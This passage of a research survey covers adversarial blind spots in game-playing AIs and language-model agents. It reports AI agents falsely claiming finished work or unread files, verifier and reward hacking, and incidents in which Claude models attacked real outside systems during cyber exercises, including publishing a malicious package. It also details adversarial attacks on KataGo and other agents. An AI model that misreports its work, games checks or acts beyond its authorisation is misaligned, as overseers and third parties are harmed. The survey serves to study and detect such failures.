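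This treats KataGo as if it moved without searching. In some games the passing adversary simulated KataGo's search too, but that multiplies the compute needed by KataGo's number of visits, which is impractical at 4,096 visits.

An adversary with random weights would lose nearly every game to a strong KataGo and learn very slowly. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, starting the adversary against an early KataGo network that did no search and moving it to a later network each time it won often enough. Once it could beat the strongest network, they increased that network's search in steps.

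Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day's computing on a V100, a graphics card for data centres. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that KataGo had used more, which lowers the share to 10%. The passing adversary needed only 20 GPU-days. The amount of compute matters because an opponent can also win by being as strong as KataGo. An exact copy would win half its games, and a copy with more training would win more, without revealing a blind spot. An opponent that takes little compute to train, plays badly against everyone else and still beats KataGo has almost certainly found one.

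Game theorists call the strongest possible opponent for a given agent its best response. The agent's exploitability is how much more that opponent wins than perfect play would guarantee. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in some small games but not in Go, so they train an opponent and take its results as a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained one with a method they call approximate best response, which uses the agent's policy network inside the opponent's search. Their opponent won 90% of games against an AlphaZero agent that played without search and 65% when the agent searched with 800 visits.

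An adversary's wins are strong evidence of a blind spot, because each one is a complete game that the victim lost under the rules. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that no blind spot exists, since a better opponent may exist. Training also tends to settle on whichever weakness is easiest to exploit. The first adversary against KataGo learned the passing trick, and Wang and colleagues found the weakness involving rings only after they blocked early passes and trained again.

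### Evenly matched agents in a card game

Two agents of similar strength can perform very differently against a trained opponent. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) compares two programs for Legends of Code and Magic, a card game with hidden hands, designed for AI competitions. The champion program, ByteRL, picks its moves with a network, without search. Rubin's agent samples possible hands for the opponent, plans a whole turn, simulates one reply and scores the outcome with a value network.

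Rubin's search agent won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained an opponent against each program. The one trained against ByteRL won 90.1% of games, and the one trained against the search agent won 61.9%.

The comparison is inexact because the agent that scored 50.5% sampled 64 possible hands and knew nothing about the opponent's deck, while the agent under attack sampled 16 and knew which cards the deck contained. With 64 samples, knowing the deck raised the score against ByteRL to 59.6%. Rubin also trained only one opponent per agent, so luck in training may account for part of the gap. Still, ByteRL had won its competition, and a match between the two programs would not have revealed that an opponent could beat ByteRL nine times out of ten.

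### One or two extra stones

Training an opponent takes a lot of compute. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) edited the board instead. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that didn't change who was winning, and looked for boards where the agent then made a mistake.

In one of the researchers' examples, Black can capture a large group of white stones by playing at E1, and KataGo with 50 visits plays there. After they add stones at B19 and P1, KataGo plays E11 instead, which saves four black stones but gives up far more.

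To decide whether a stone mattered, they used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner. An attack on the agent's evaluation counted as a success if it met three conditions, measured in percentage points of winning chance:

- The examiner's evaluations of the original and altered boards were at most 10 points apart.
- The agent's evaluation of the original board was within 15 points of the examiner's.
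- The agent's evaluation of the altered board was at least 50 points away from the examiner's.

An average game yielded about 600,000 altered boards, far too many to examine at 800 visits each. But the first and third conditions together imply that the agent's value for the altered board differs from the examiner's value for the original by at least 50 − 10 = 40 points. The program could check this without running the examiner again, and the check eliminated more than 99% of the candidates.

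An attack could also target the choice of move. It succeeded if the stones made the agent switch from a good move to one that lost at least 50 points. The table shows how often each kind of attack worked against KataGo in 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

| KataGo's search | Games with a false evaluation | Games with a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| Network only | 100% | 100% |
| 10 visits | 95% | 100% |
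| 25 visits | 89% | 100% |
| 50 visits | 58% | 68% |

A game counts as a success if at least one altered board succeeds. At 50 visits, the search for a losing move evaluated an average of about 90,000 boards per game, so a computer can easily find the failures, but they are rare among the boards tried.

Lan and colleagues asked three amateur players to check 100 examples. In 90% of them, the players soon agreed that the added stones were meaningless, and after more thought they accepted the rest. Shown the agent's original move as a hint, the players could see that its new move was a mistake in every case where it had used no search, but in only 70% of cases where it had searched, because those errors were subtler. For NoGo, a relative of Go that has no human experts, the researchers used a weaker program as the judge. It had lost all 1,000 of its games against the agent, yet it identified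 a bad mistake by the agent's network in half of the 20 games tested.

The network is vulnerable partly because its input includes the most recent moves and it relies heavily on the last one. The added stones appear in that input as the latest moves. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's policy over two versions of the move history, the success rate of adding one stone against KataGo's network fell from 84% to 58%, but adding two stones still worked in 89% of games.

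Wang and colleagues object that the altered history is unrealistic because it shows KataGo playing a pointless move it would not have chosen. An attacker who could force moves would have simpler ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't steer an agent into these positions. They in turn criticise the passing adversary because its wins depend on counting dead stones, but this objection doesn't apply to the ring attack.

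The method is also limited by the choice of examiner. It finds places where a shallow search goes wrong and a deeper one doesn't, so it can easily miss a blind spot that the agent and the examiner share, such as KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups.

### A map of errors on a football pitch

An adversary usually finds one weakness at a time. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents MADRID, a method for finding many different ones. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example of each kind instead of a single best example overall. The researchers tested it on TiZero, a program that had learned simulated eleven-a-side football in 45 days of training.

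MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. For every cell it compares TiZero with 51 reference players, of which 48 are earlier versions of TiZero and three are simple bots that come with the game. Each of the 8,160 combinations has room for one starting situation. Like the genetic algorithm that Fluri and colleagues used on chess positions, MADRID makes small changes to situations it has already found. It keeps the new one if it has a higher value of

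$$V(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero})$$

V is the first player's average result against the second, with +1 for scoring the next goal, −1 for conceding it and 0 for neither. The best possible player would do at least as well as the reference player, so the difference is a lower bound on TiZero's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best possible player would. MADRID can therefore estimate regret without anyone knowing the best way to play.

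In about 90% of the situations MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference player did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and failed to tackle opponents who moved slowly with the ball. MADRID found high-regret situations all over the pitch.

The size of the regret is less certain. MADRID averages only four plays of each situation and keeps the highest result, so its figures are probably too high, for the same reason that a chosen move tends to look too good. It can also place the players anywhere, so some of these situations may never arise in a match. It can detect an error only if at least one reference player avoids it. TiZero doesn't search, so the experiment doesn't show how much look-ahead would have corrected.

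### KataGo's repairs

KataGo's developers began repairing the ring mistake in December 2022. They started 0.08% of the self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring attack already under way, and later added other cyclic positions that online players had found. Before the repair, KataGo had lost every game it played without search against the original adversary. By May 2023, it won 1,882 of 2,000 such games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack project's website.

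Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against repaired networks for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with two later networks.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Newer cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
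| May 2024 | Same | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Another new cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Same as previous row | 65,536 | 56% |

The drop from 65% to 3% followed another repair in February 2024, when KataGo's developer added positions from the newer adversary's games to the training data. After 293 GPU-days of extra training, the next adversary won with a larger, oblong ring.

The repairs may have narrowed the weakness. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, possibly because few other shapes still worked. But KataGo had not learned a general rule about rings. A person who can deal with one of these attacks can almost certainly deal with all of them, by capturing the stones trapped inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties.

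### The gift

One adversary found a mistake unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues began its training from a copy of the original adversary saved before it had learned to attack rings, hoping the new one would explore more widely. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play. Training it took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

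KataGo plays a move that lets the adversary capture two stones, and then needs to capture one stone back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the points where the rule forbids a move. Even without the rule, giving up the two stones would have gained KataGo nothing.

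A reader of *Beyond the Board* thought this looked more like the horizon effect, with the collapse just far enough away that the network fails to detect it. The results partly support this, because the gift adversary loses its advantage as KataGo searches more, and with less search than the best ring attacks do.

The adversary needed some supervision to find the mistake. During training, it learned to prolong games with long ko fights until they reached the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. At one point, 59% of games ended that way. The adversary stopped only after Tseng and colleagues counted these games as losses, and then as worse than ordinary losses.

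KataGo's developer found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions that the gift adversary exploits, so the mistake was not new. The adversary still did poorly against those networks, most likely because it had learned how to lead one particular network into the positions.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic repair. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that adversary. Then the adversary trained against the improved victim. After nine rounds, they tested the final victim against the ninth adversary, which it had not met in training, and against two others trained separately.

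| Adversary | Training cost, as a share of the victim's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stalling | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

All three adversaries attack the victim's rings. The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones one move from capture. The victim could save its ring by capturing some of them, but fills the ring's last liberty instead. The stalling adversary starts by passing several times. When it plays Black, the victim could pass too and win on komi, but a KataGo setting meant to prevent careless passes stops it.

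The final victim was also weaker at ordinary Go. With both networks using 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it had started from. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength in return for robustness, but they also switched off several of KataGo's usual training features, so the games against adversaries may not be the only cause of the decline.

### What the repairs achieved

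Defending against a fixed adversary took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. With 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the previous adversary. If researchers could produce attacks faster, they could train a victim on many more of them, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection might eventually protect it completely.

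More search also helped the repaired agents against some attacks. The original adversary still won most of its games against the unrepaired KataGo at ten million visits, while the atari and stalling adversaries won only about 5% against the nine-round victim at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computation for each percentage point of win rate against a repaired network than against the original. They thought it plausible that much more of this retraining would make attacks require too much computation to be practical.

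Not all of the compute figures support that conclusion, however. After 500 GPU-days of training, the atari adversary was winning over 60% of its games against the nine-round victim at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to beat the original KataGo. The atari adversary's progress stalled when the victim searched more, but that isn't conclusive, because the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

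### What passing an old test proves

The May 2024 network won all 200 of its test games against the gift adversary at 512 visits. If its true loss rate were above about 1.5%, it would have less than a 5% chance of winning 200 independent games in a row, so the repair clearly worked. But the 1.5% applies only to the positions this adversary creates. The same network lost 56% of its games to the adversary with the oblong ring, even with 128 times as much search.

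Surviving a new attack is better evidence of robustness, but the attack may just have been weak. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversaries did badly against the victims they were training to beat, so those victims looked robust, but the ninth adversary later beat all of them. Similarly, the December 2023 network, playing at 65,536 visits, lost 27% of its games to the adversary trained against it and 35% to the adversary trained against the May 2024 network. The second adversary's extra training used only about a quarter as much compute.

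*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows how much an attacker's training settings can matter. The researchers trained six defences and tested each against 432 attackers that differed only in those settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. Reusing the attacker that worked best on the old agent can therefore make a repaired agent look safer than it is. A fair test requires training new attackers against the repaired agent, with varied settings and starting points, and reporting how often they won and how much computation they used.

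As far as is known, no one has publicly tested KataGo's current networks this way. In May 2024 the project began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their software would have needed substantial changes. It therefore remains unclear whether the newest versions still lose ring-shaped groups of stones.

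## Do planning agents built on language models misjudge in the same way?

Planning agents built on language models make some of the same misjudgments as Go programs, along with others that a Go program can't make. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and an agent built on one uses that text to write code, operate software or control a robot. It can plan by generating several possible next steps and choosing the one with the best score. Its parts correspond roughly to those of an AlphaZero-style program:

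| Go program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Policy network, which proposes moves | Language model, which proposes candidate steps |
| Position reached after a move | Predicted outcome of a step |
| Value network | Verifier (a model or program that scores steps or results), or the agent's own estimate of success |
| Final result under the rules | Whether the task is really done |

Planning agents are a poor match for Go programs wherever Go relies on its rules. A Go program applies the rules exactly during its search, so every position it evaluates could really arise. An agent planning to change a customer's flight has to predict how the booking system will respond, and it may be wrong. A game of Go also ends after two consecutive passes and is then scored, but an agent that has tried to repair a program may never find out whether the repair works.

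### Choosing among many candidates

The simplest search with a verifier is best-of-N, in which a model generates N complete answers and the verifier picks one. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested it in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* on 60 small programming tasks. Each program was a short sequence of arithmetic operations, and its true quality was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. One verifier ran the programs, and the other was a simple statistical model trained on 1,000 scored programs per task. Its only inputs were which operations a program contained, which ones were adjacent, and how many there were.

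Programs picked at random had an average quality of 0.079. When the verifier that ran the programs selected from 2,048 candidates, the average rose to 0.831. With the learned verifier, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, while the score it gave the selected programs kept rising.

Ordinary random error can't explain that fall. Let P be a candidate's score and G its true quality, both in standard deviations from their averages. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

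$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

where Z is noise independent of P. The verifier's choice depends only on P, so Z averages zero for the chosen candidate, whose expected quality is therefore ρ times its expected score. With ρ = 0.5, the best of ten candidates scores 1.54 on average and is worth 0.77. The best of a thousand scores 3.24 and is worth 1.62. The score becomes more and more inflated, as the optimizer's curse predicts, but the choice still improves. Quality falls only if the verifier's errors are concentrated among the candidates with the highest scores, as they would be if certain combinations of operations always scored well and seldom worked.

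The collapse did not recur in a larger test with about ten billion possible programs. With a weak learned verifier, quality stopped improving at 256 candidates, where it was 0.191. It was 0.184 at 4,096 candidates, a difference that could be chance. With a stronger one, quality was still improving at 4,096 candidates, where it reached 0.357.

Reddy M and Karmakar also used language models as verifiers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote up to 32 solutions to each of a set of short Python exercises, and a language model scored them without running them. With Haiku as the judge, the chosen solution had 83.5% of the quality of the best one available when there were two candidates, and 72.9% when there were 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the figures were 85.5% and 82.1%, a drop that may be due to chance. Haiku's choices didn't necessarily get worse, because the best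 available solution improves as candidates are added. But on 13% of the problems where the candidates differed in quality, at least one solution scored 0.8 or more with the judge and 0.2 or less on the tests. Haiku hadn't been asked to write deceptive code, but with enough ordinary attempts, some will be wrong in a way that the judge misses.

### Discarding the right path

A verifier can do more damage when it scores unfinished work. In step-level beam search, a language model writes several versions of the next step, the verifier keeps the best few, and the model continues from those. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this with repeated sampling, where the model writes whole solutions independently. The experiments used two small models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a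 harder set from competitions. A problem counted as solved if at least one finished solution was correct.

When each method produced a single solution, the verifier helped, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. At 32 solutions it hurt, and beam search trailed repeated sampling by about 5 to 10 points on GSM8K and 20 to 30 on MATH. The next table gives the difference on MATH for DeepSeekMath with a verifier that predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer.

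| Problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Hardest level | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Hardest level, left out of training | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

Yu and colleagues traced between 77% and 89% of the failed searches to the verifier. In these searches, the verifier at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. This resembles a Go program neglecting the decisive move, except that MCTS can return to a neglected move later, while beam search can't return to a discarded partial solution.

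The comparison is somewhat unfair to beam search, because someone who doesn't know the answer would still need a verifier to pick the correct solution out of 32. Both models are also far weaker than those in use in 2026. The selection problem is more general, however. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, true quality in best-of-N either changes in only one direction as N grows or peaks at a single point, after which further sampling only lowers it.

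Many agents never get that far, because their developers generate only a few attempts per task. *SWE-World* (2026) reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. The agent fixed 55.0% of them in one attempt and 68.2% when a learned verifier chose among eight attempts. That verifier predicts a test report before scoring each attempt. Two verifiers without this step reached about 59.5% on the same attempts, and one of them stopped improving at about five attempts.

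A small verifier can also improve on much larger agents. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a verifier with four billion parameters chose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The attempts it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. A learned verifier can therefore be well worth using, but one that helps when choosing among a few candidates may not help when choosing among thousands.

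### Search with a sound verifier

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong result. Suppose an agent writes proofs that are valid 1% of the time and keeps trying until the verifier accepts one. With a sound verifier, the chance of having a valid proof after 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. If a learned verifier instead accepts every valid proof and 1% of the invalid ones, then out of 10,000 attempts it accepts 100 valid proofs and 99 invalid ones. The accepted proof is therefore wrong about half the time, and allowing more attempts doesn't change that.

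Proof checkers such as Lean come very close to this ideal. The agent writes its proof in a formal language, and the checker tests each step against fixed rules of logic. This gives the agent something like the certain result at the end of a game of Go. Its own judgment about which steps look promising can be poor, and it will lose time, but it won't end up with a false proof. As early as 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the standard of a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad after practising on millions of problems with Lean as the judge, as Reddy M and Karmakar recount. (The guarantee runs in one direction only. If the agent finds no proof, the statement may still be true.)

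The same contrast appears in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) started from one model and trained it for 150 steps against different verifiers, while an exact verifier recorded the true score.

| Verifier used in training | Score it reported at the end | True score, start | True score, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.731 | 0.871 |
| Degraded | 0.940 | 0.731 | 0.667 |

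The exact verifier's 0.871 is an average over two runs on cases the model had not trained on. Exploiting a verifier's error during search spoils one answer, but training on the same error changes the model and so affects later tasks too.

Even a sound verifier checks a program only against its written specification. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model with Dafny's verdicts as part of the reward. The model's reward rose early in training, but later its results on new problems fell behind its results on the training problems. The paper warns that its reward curve measures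 success at passing the verifier, "not necessarily semantic progress on the original tasks".

Software tests give weaker assurance than a proof because they cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Most tasks people give agents, such as planning a trip or judging a business proposal, have no sound verifier.

### Planning inside a learned world

An agent that can't try out its steps has to predict their effects. A network that makes such predictions is called a world model. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies planning with world models that work from images instead of language. The study isolates a problem that any planner faces when it relies on learned predictions.

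In one task, the agent has to pass through a door from one room to another. The planner tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every round.

| Rounds of planning | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

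Between rounds 11 and 30, the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking while the true distance grew. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved with an earlier plan. The researchers could directly compare the earlier and failing plans on 61 of these problems, and the world model rated the failing plan as better every time.

The planner looks for low predicted distances, which can come from a good plan or from a mistake in the world model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains why the planner easily finds such mistakes. World models usually learn from recordings of competent behaviour, but a planner can combine actions in ways that no recording contains. Predictions for those combinations are less accurate, and each error feeds into the next prediction. In the two-room task, part of the trouble came from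 training data in which the recorded positions didn't always match the images. With a world model retrained on corrected positions, the planner reached the goal 82% of the time.

More search helped KataGo somewhat even against the cyclic adversary, because KataGo applies the real rules of Go at every step of its search. An agent that searches with a learned model of its environment has only that model's predictions to go on, so searching deeper can't correct the model's errors. The agent gets a correction only when it acts and observes what happens.

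This limits what the experiment shows about working robots, since most of them look again and replan after a few actions. The losses also varied widely across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. Seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved along the way, while the other six lost 8% or less.

Chess has exact rules, so it can be used to test what language models learn about the world from text. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small models, of the same type as language models, only on lists of chess moves. The best one predicted a legal move 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. If its errors were independent, it would make an illegal move in about one in a hundred 50-move games.

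The researchers then had each model play Black against an adversary that always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each test consisted of 1,000 games from different openings. Most models made an illegal move in almost every game. A model trained on ten million random games did so in 97.2% of its test games.

A model trained on 16 million games between people seemed much sounder in tests that began with openings from those games, failing in fewer than 40% of games. When play began with 60 random legal moves instead, it failed in 86.4%. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the model looked sound in the first tests because it steered play back towards familiar positions.

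Like KataGo's blind spot, the weakness was nearly invisible in ordinary games, but an adversary could trigger it deliberately. KataGo, however, misjudges rings of stones on a board that its program represents correctly, while these models can lose track of what is possible on the board. A planner using one of them might therefore give a sensible score to a position that can't exist. The models were tiny by current standards and did no search, so their failure rates are weak evidence about large language models.

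### Declaring success

Many language-model agents work one step at a time, looking at each result and deciding for themselves when they have finished, without comparing candidates. Their closest equivalent to a win rate is their own estimate of whether they have succeeded. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 difficult software repairs and then asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely each repair was to be correct.

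| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Across all the ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher. Comparing the models would not have helped much to catch these errors, because when the researchers asked for an estimate before any work had begun, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Their agreement was a sign of a common error, as it is with several Go networks that all misjudge rings.

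Newer agents still report successes that didn't happen. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent might say it had issued a refund when the database contained none. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot and stated at the end whether they had completed the task.

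| Task | Agent | Failed attempts | Agent claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | Eight models | 393 | 45% |
| Retail service | Eight models | 895 | 48% |
| Telecom service | Eight models | 442 | 3% |
| Robot control | Claude Opus 5, two set-ups | 79 | 30% |
| Robot control | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 15% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the problem was gone, which may be why false claims were rare there. Advani cautions that these were the only tasks with such a check and might differ from the others in other ways. The rate of false claims also varied widely by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to produce written arguments that an action must have worked instead of checking.

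For a user, the more useful figure is how often a claim of success is true. In the robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra was right in 54 of its 57 claims of success (95%), and Claude Opus 5 was right in 66 of 90 (73%). Part of the difference comes from Astra's higher success rate, since an agent that fails less often has fewer failures to misreport.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents had done the work they described. Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, reviewed sets of files small enough to read in full. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full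 review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Not all of these clearly count as confident misjudgments. KataGo's 99% is the number its search uses, whereas a sentence such as "I have reviewed all files" need not reflect any estimate inside the model. Training may have favoured such sentences simply because people and automatic graders like to read them. The agent's own transcript recorded which files it had opened. The false statement could come from a mistaken belief about the work or from a habit of reporting success, and the statement alone doesn't show which.

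### Real systems taken for a simulation

That ambiguity is central to four incidents that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed in September 2026. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models gained access to real computer systems belonging to outsiders. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the exercises had been set up wrongly and they had it.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. When outside security scanners picked up the package, the model treated the scanners as part of the exercise.

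Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model had received during the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. So it could read the evidence correctly, but not during a long task that it had already committed to. When asked about real-world effects soon after it decided to publish the package, the model acknowledged possible real effects in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published, it acknowledged them in almost none.

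So far, the case looks much like a Go program's misjudgment. The model was very confident in a false assessment, acted on it, and became no less certain as contrary evidence came in. If the assessment had been the whole cause, correcting it should have changed the model's behaviour, just as KataGo would defend its ring if its network rated the ring as in danger. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run from just before the decision to publish, with added signs that the systems were real. The model's reasoning then acknowledged that they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it published stayed at about 45%.

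The model stopped publishing the package as it had before only when told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise worked 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic therefore describes two faults: biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to continue with a task despite possible harm. In July it attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. It now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their beliefs.

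The comparison with a value error is weaker still for the incident with Claude Opus 4.7, which involved a question of permission that doesn't arise in Go, where every legal move is allowed. The model correctly concluded that its target was a real company, but it attacked anyway because it assumed the exercise covered any system it could reach whose name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

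## Which detection methods work on language-model agents?

A detection method has to pick out the bad decisions from among many good ones without already knowing that something went wrong. Anthropic had that knowledge when it replayed its cybersecurity incidents. The most reliable method is to check the real outcome, such as by looking in the database for the refund the agent says it issued. Developers have also adapted most of the methods used on game programs. These usually separate successes from failures better than chance, though often only a little, and they work worst on mistakes that an agent makes every time.

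### How many alarms are real

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 confident decisions and 2% of them are wrong. An alarm catches 70% of the wrong decisions but also goes off for 5% of the right ones.

| Decisions | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 140 |
| Right | 9,800 | 490 |
| All | 10,000 | 630 |

Only 140 of the 630 alarms, about 22%, flag real errors, and 60 of the 200 errors set off no alarm. Halving the false alarms would raise the share of alarms that flag real errors to 36%, whereas catching all 200 errors would raise it only to 29%.

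Advani built an alarm of about this quality for customer-service agents that falsely claim to have made refunds or bookings. It is a simple classifier that learns which words tend to accompany these false claims. About 7% of the conversations it judged ended in a false claim. When it flagged the most suspicious 10%, it caught 72% of the false claims, and half of its alarms were correct. It raised false alarms on about 5% of the conversations without a false claim. An alarm becomes less reliable as the agent improves. If the agent falsely claimed success in only 2% of conversations, about a fifth of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

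Researchers often summarise such a score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the scores of successes and failures follow two normal curves of equal width, an alarm that wrongly flags 5% of successes catches only 18% of failures at an AUROC of 0.70. Catching 70% of failures at the same false-alarm rate takes an AUROC of about 0.94. Advani's classifier reached that level when the test conversations could involve tasks from its training, but only 0.83 on new tasks, so the 72% may be optimistic for an agent whose tasks keep changing.

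### Consistency checks on language models

The consistency checks that exposed errors in chess engines also suit forecasting, where nobody yet knows the right answers. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues put related questions to GPT-4 and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's answers strongly violated this rule in 10.9% of pairs. Rewording a question produced strong violations in 12.5% of cases, and 16% of questions about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as world records, also produced them. The rate of strong violations was 58.8% for Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A.

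Newer models still give contradictory forecasts. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and a higher chance that it would control at least 75%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), however, reports excellent scores for most models on two simple consistency checks, possibly because a model contradicts itself less when it is given the related outcomes together.

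Removing the contradictions does not necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of reconciling the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 system that searches the news. It measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The last column covers nested questions like the one about Donbass.

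| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile forecasts using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Mathematical adjustment to consistent values | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without that training | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every violation of this kind but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model did best on accuracy, but it lost most of its advantage when the researchers withheld the reasoning, and the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%.

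Consistency checks can help rank forecasters by accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared ten checks with later accuracy. On one set of questions, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, where a higher score means lower accuracy. On another set, the correlation for the check on opposites was −0.36, so forecasters with more violations tended to be slightly more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording.

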